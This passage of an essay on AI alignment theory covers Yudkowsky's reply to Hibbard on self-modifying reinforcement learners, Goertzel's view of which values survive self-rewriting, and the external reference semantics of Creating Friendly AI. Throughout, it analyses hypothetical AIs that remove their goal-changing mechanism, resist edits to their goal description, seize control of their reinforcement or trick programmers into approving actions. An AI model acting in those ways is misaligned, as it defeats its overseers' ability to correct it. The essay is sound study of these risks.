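In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky applied this to reinforcement. A reinforcement learner has a mechanism that changes its goals in response to events. Once the learner can rewrite itself, it will evaluate that mechanism by its current goals. The mechanism's only effect is to make the learner's future self pursue something else, which is bad by those goals, so the learner removes it. Yudkowsky wrote that such a system "flash-freezes itself the moment it becomes capable of self-modification".

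A long delay makes this worse. If the assistant becomes able to rewrite itself in 2029 but its first ten-year results don't arrive until 2036, it will freeze whatever values it had at the start, before any long-term result could change them.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky must be picturing a crude learner that lacks the simulation of the world a good reinforcement learner needs for credit assignment. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed such a simulation and didn't see how it changed anything. He seems right, since an AI that predicts well can also predict what the mechanism will do to its goals.

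Hibbard's distinction between an AI's motives and its means suggests a better defence. If the AI's fixed end is human happiness and reinforcement only teaches it what makes people happy, then removing the reinforcement would make it worse at achieving that end, so it would have reason to keep learning. But this defence depends on the end being fixed, and Yudkowsky's argument applies again if the AI learns its ends from outcomes. The developers could try to avoid this by making its end "whatever future reinforcement favours", but then it would have a reason to control the reinforcement, as the child did when she chose which parent to ask.

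The argument assumes an AI that plans far ahead, has access to its own workings and judges everything by its current goals. A system that follows habits might never try to remove anything. So the argument is a reason for concern about very capable AIs, not a prediction about every system that learns by reinforcement.

### Which values would last

Ben Goertzel (2002) asked which values would survive if an AI rewrote itself many times. He thought abstract ones had the best chance because, in his theory of how minds work, general concepts help control the more specific ones below them. Yudkowsky had proposed friendliness to humans as an AI's top goal. Goertzel expected self-modification to overturn that goal because he considered it too specific, and unnatural for a mind very unlike ours.

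Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AI to have into "Easy" and "Hard". The Easy values include creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of them and preserving those that have proved valuable. A programmer can define these mathematically and build them in from the start. The Hard values include life and happiness, which a young AI wouldn't yet have the concepts to recognise. People would have to teach it these values by giving it pleasure when it was around living things and happy people. He expected the Easy values to last longest, followed by the Hard ones and then narrow rules such as "be good to humans".

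Goertzel repeatedly called all this speculation and said that nobody had the theory needed to estimate the probabilities. Even if he was right about which values last, a value that lasts isn't necessarily a good one. An AI might still value varied patterns after many revisions, but conclude that people are a poor source of them. On his account, the values that protect people are also among those most likely to disappear. Goertzel saw this problem too, since he treated the question of which values would survive separately from how to give an AI the values we want.

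### A target outside the AI

The alternative is objectively defined friendliness, a target that doesn't depend on how the AI's past actions turned out. The simplest version fails Yudkowsky's own test, because an AI with a fixed description of its goal will defend that description even if the programmers got it wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* tries to avoid this by changing how the AI understands its goal.

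| The AI's understanding of its goal | What follows |
|---|---|
| Achieve whatever my concept of Friendliness contains | It can replace the contents with something easier |
| Achieve this description of Friendliness | It resists all changes to the description |
| Achieve the real thing that this description approximates | It wants to correct the description |

Yudkowsky called the understanding in the last row *external reference semantics*, because the AI takes the word "Friendliness" to refer to something outside its mind, as an astronomer's description refers to a planet.

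If the AI is 90 percent sure that a plan fits its description of Friendliness, and 90 percent sure that the description is right, it can be only 81 percent sure that the plan is Friendly. Learning more about Friendliness could help it choose a better plan, so it has a reason to listen to the programmers and to keep the mechanism that lets them correct it. The AI would also let them remove its third goal if they had good reason to think that goal was a mistake.

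In Yudkowsky's example of how the AI would learn from the programmers' statements, the AI starts out 90 percent sure that an action is Friendly. It believes that the programmers usually speak up when an action is Friendly, nearly always object when it isn't, and are seldom wrong. If they call the action Friendly, the AI's confidence rises to 99.86 percent. If they call it unfriendly, the AI becomes 99.9 percent sure that they are right. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly rises to about 95 percent, because they would probably have objected to a bad action.

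This also gives the AI a reason not to manipulate the programmers. If it tricks one of them into typing that an action is Friendly, the statement no longer depends on whether the action is Friendly, so it is no more evidence than a note the AI put in the envelope itself. Armstrong and colleagues would call this process uninfluenceable, provided the AI has an accurate idea of why people say what they say.

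Programmers could easily build something that only looks like this. Yudkowsky warned that an AI might have numbers labelled as probabilities that actually measure how strongly it wants each thing. Whatever event adjusted those numbers would then become its real goal. The AI would also learn to trust the programmers from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky thought this circularity was unavoidable but not fatal. Their assurances could not restore the AI's trust, though, if it found independent reasons to distrust them.

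He added another safeguard in case the whole design was wrong. The AI would regard its own code as the product of human intentions that might have gone astray, much as a typist who sees "frqendly" knows that she meant "friendly" and corrects it. If the programmers told the AI that they should never have designed it as they did, it would ideally rebuild itself accordingly.

The hardest part is saying what the AI's description is supposed to approximate. Yudkowsky's answer in 2001 was roughly what remains after overlaying the moral tendencies that nearly all humans share. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones would add up. On this view, if one child wants the whole candy bar and another wants to share it equally, the fair answer is half each, not the three-quarters and a quarter that splitting the difference between their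 demands would give. A majority would decide what counts as fair at the most basic level.

Many people would find that attractive, but it is a moral choice. A Buddhist or a defender of animals might reasonably ask why human tendencies should decide the matter. Hibbard's point that values come only from other values therefore applies to Yudkowsky too.

### What a fixed target still needs

If someone did find the right target, using it would have two advantages over learning values from long-term effects. Developers wouldn't have to wait for late outcomes to learn what the AI should aim at, and the AI couldn't make a bad policy count as good by changing people until they approved of it.

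An AI with a fixed target would still have to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Suppose its target is to help users become the people they would, on reflection, want to be. Whether it should contradict them more then depends on how ten years of being contradicted changes people. The evidence about this is still late, thinly spread and mixed with the effects of other causes. Developers would need it to learn which behavior achieves the target, even though they would not be using it to learn what is good.

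It seems better to have the right target and poor predictions than the reverse. An AI with the right target will try to correct its mistakes, while one with the wrong target will do more harm as its predictions improve. But a fixed target also has to cover how the AI may change people, and what it should do when they change their minds. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that treats this ambition as the correct standard will push him into poetry, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate his life.

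Armstrong and colleagues point out that even an instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", and that people must settle a great deal rigorously in advance to make a process uninfluenceable. This conflicts with the need to correct the definitions later. Making them easier to change lets people fix mistakes sooner, but it also means the AI can gain more by influencing those people. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise, a process that is almost impossible to rig but easier to specify and modify.

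People can find some mistakes in a definition by thinking about it. Hibbard found the error in his 2001 proposal before anyone had built the machine. Other mistakes may show only after people have lived with the results, as Dewey would have expected. If the harm takes ten years to appear, a fixed definition will stay uncorrected for those ten years.
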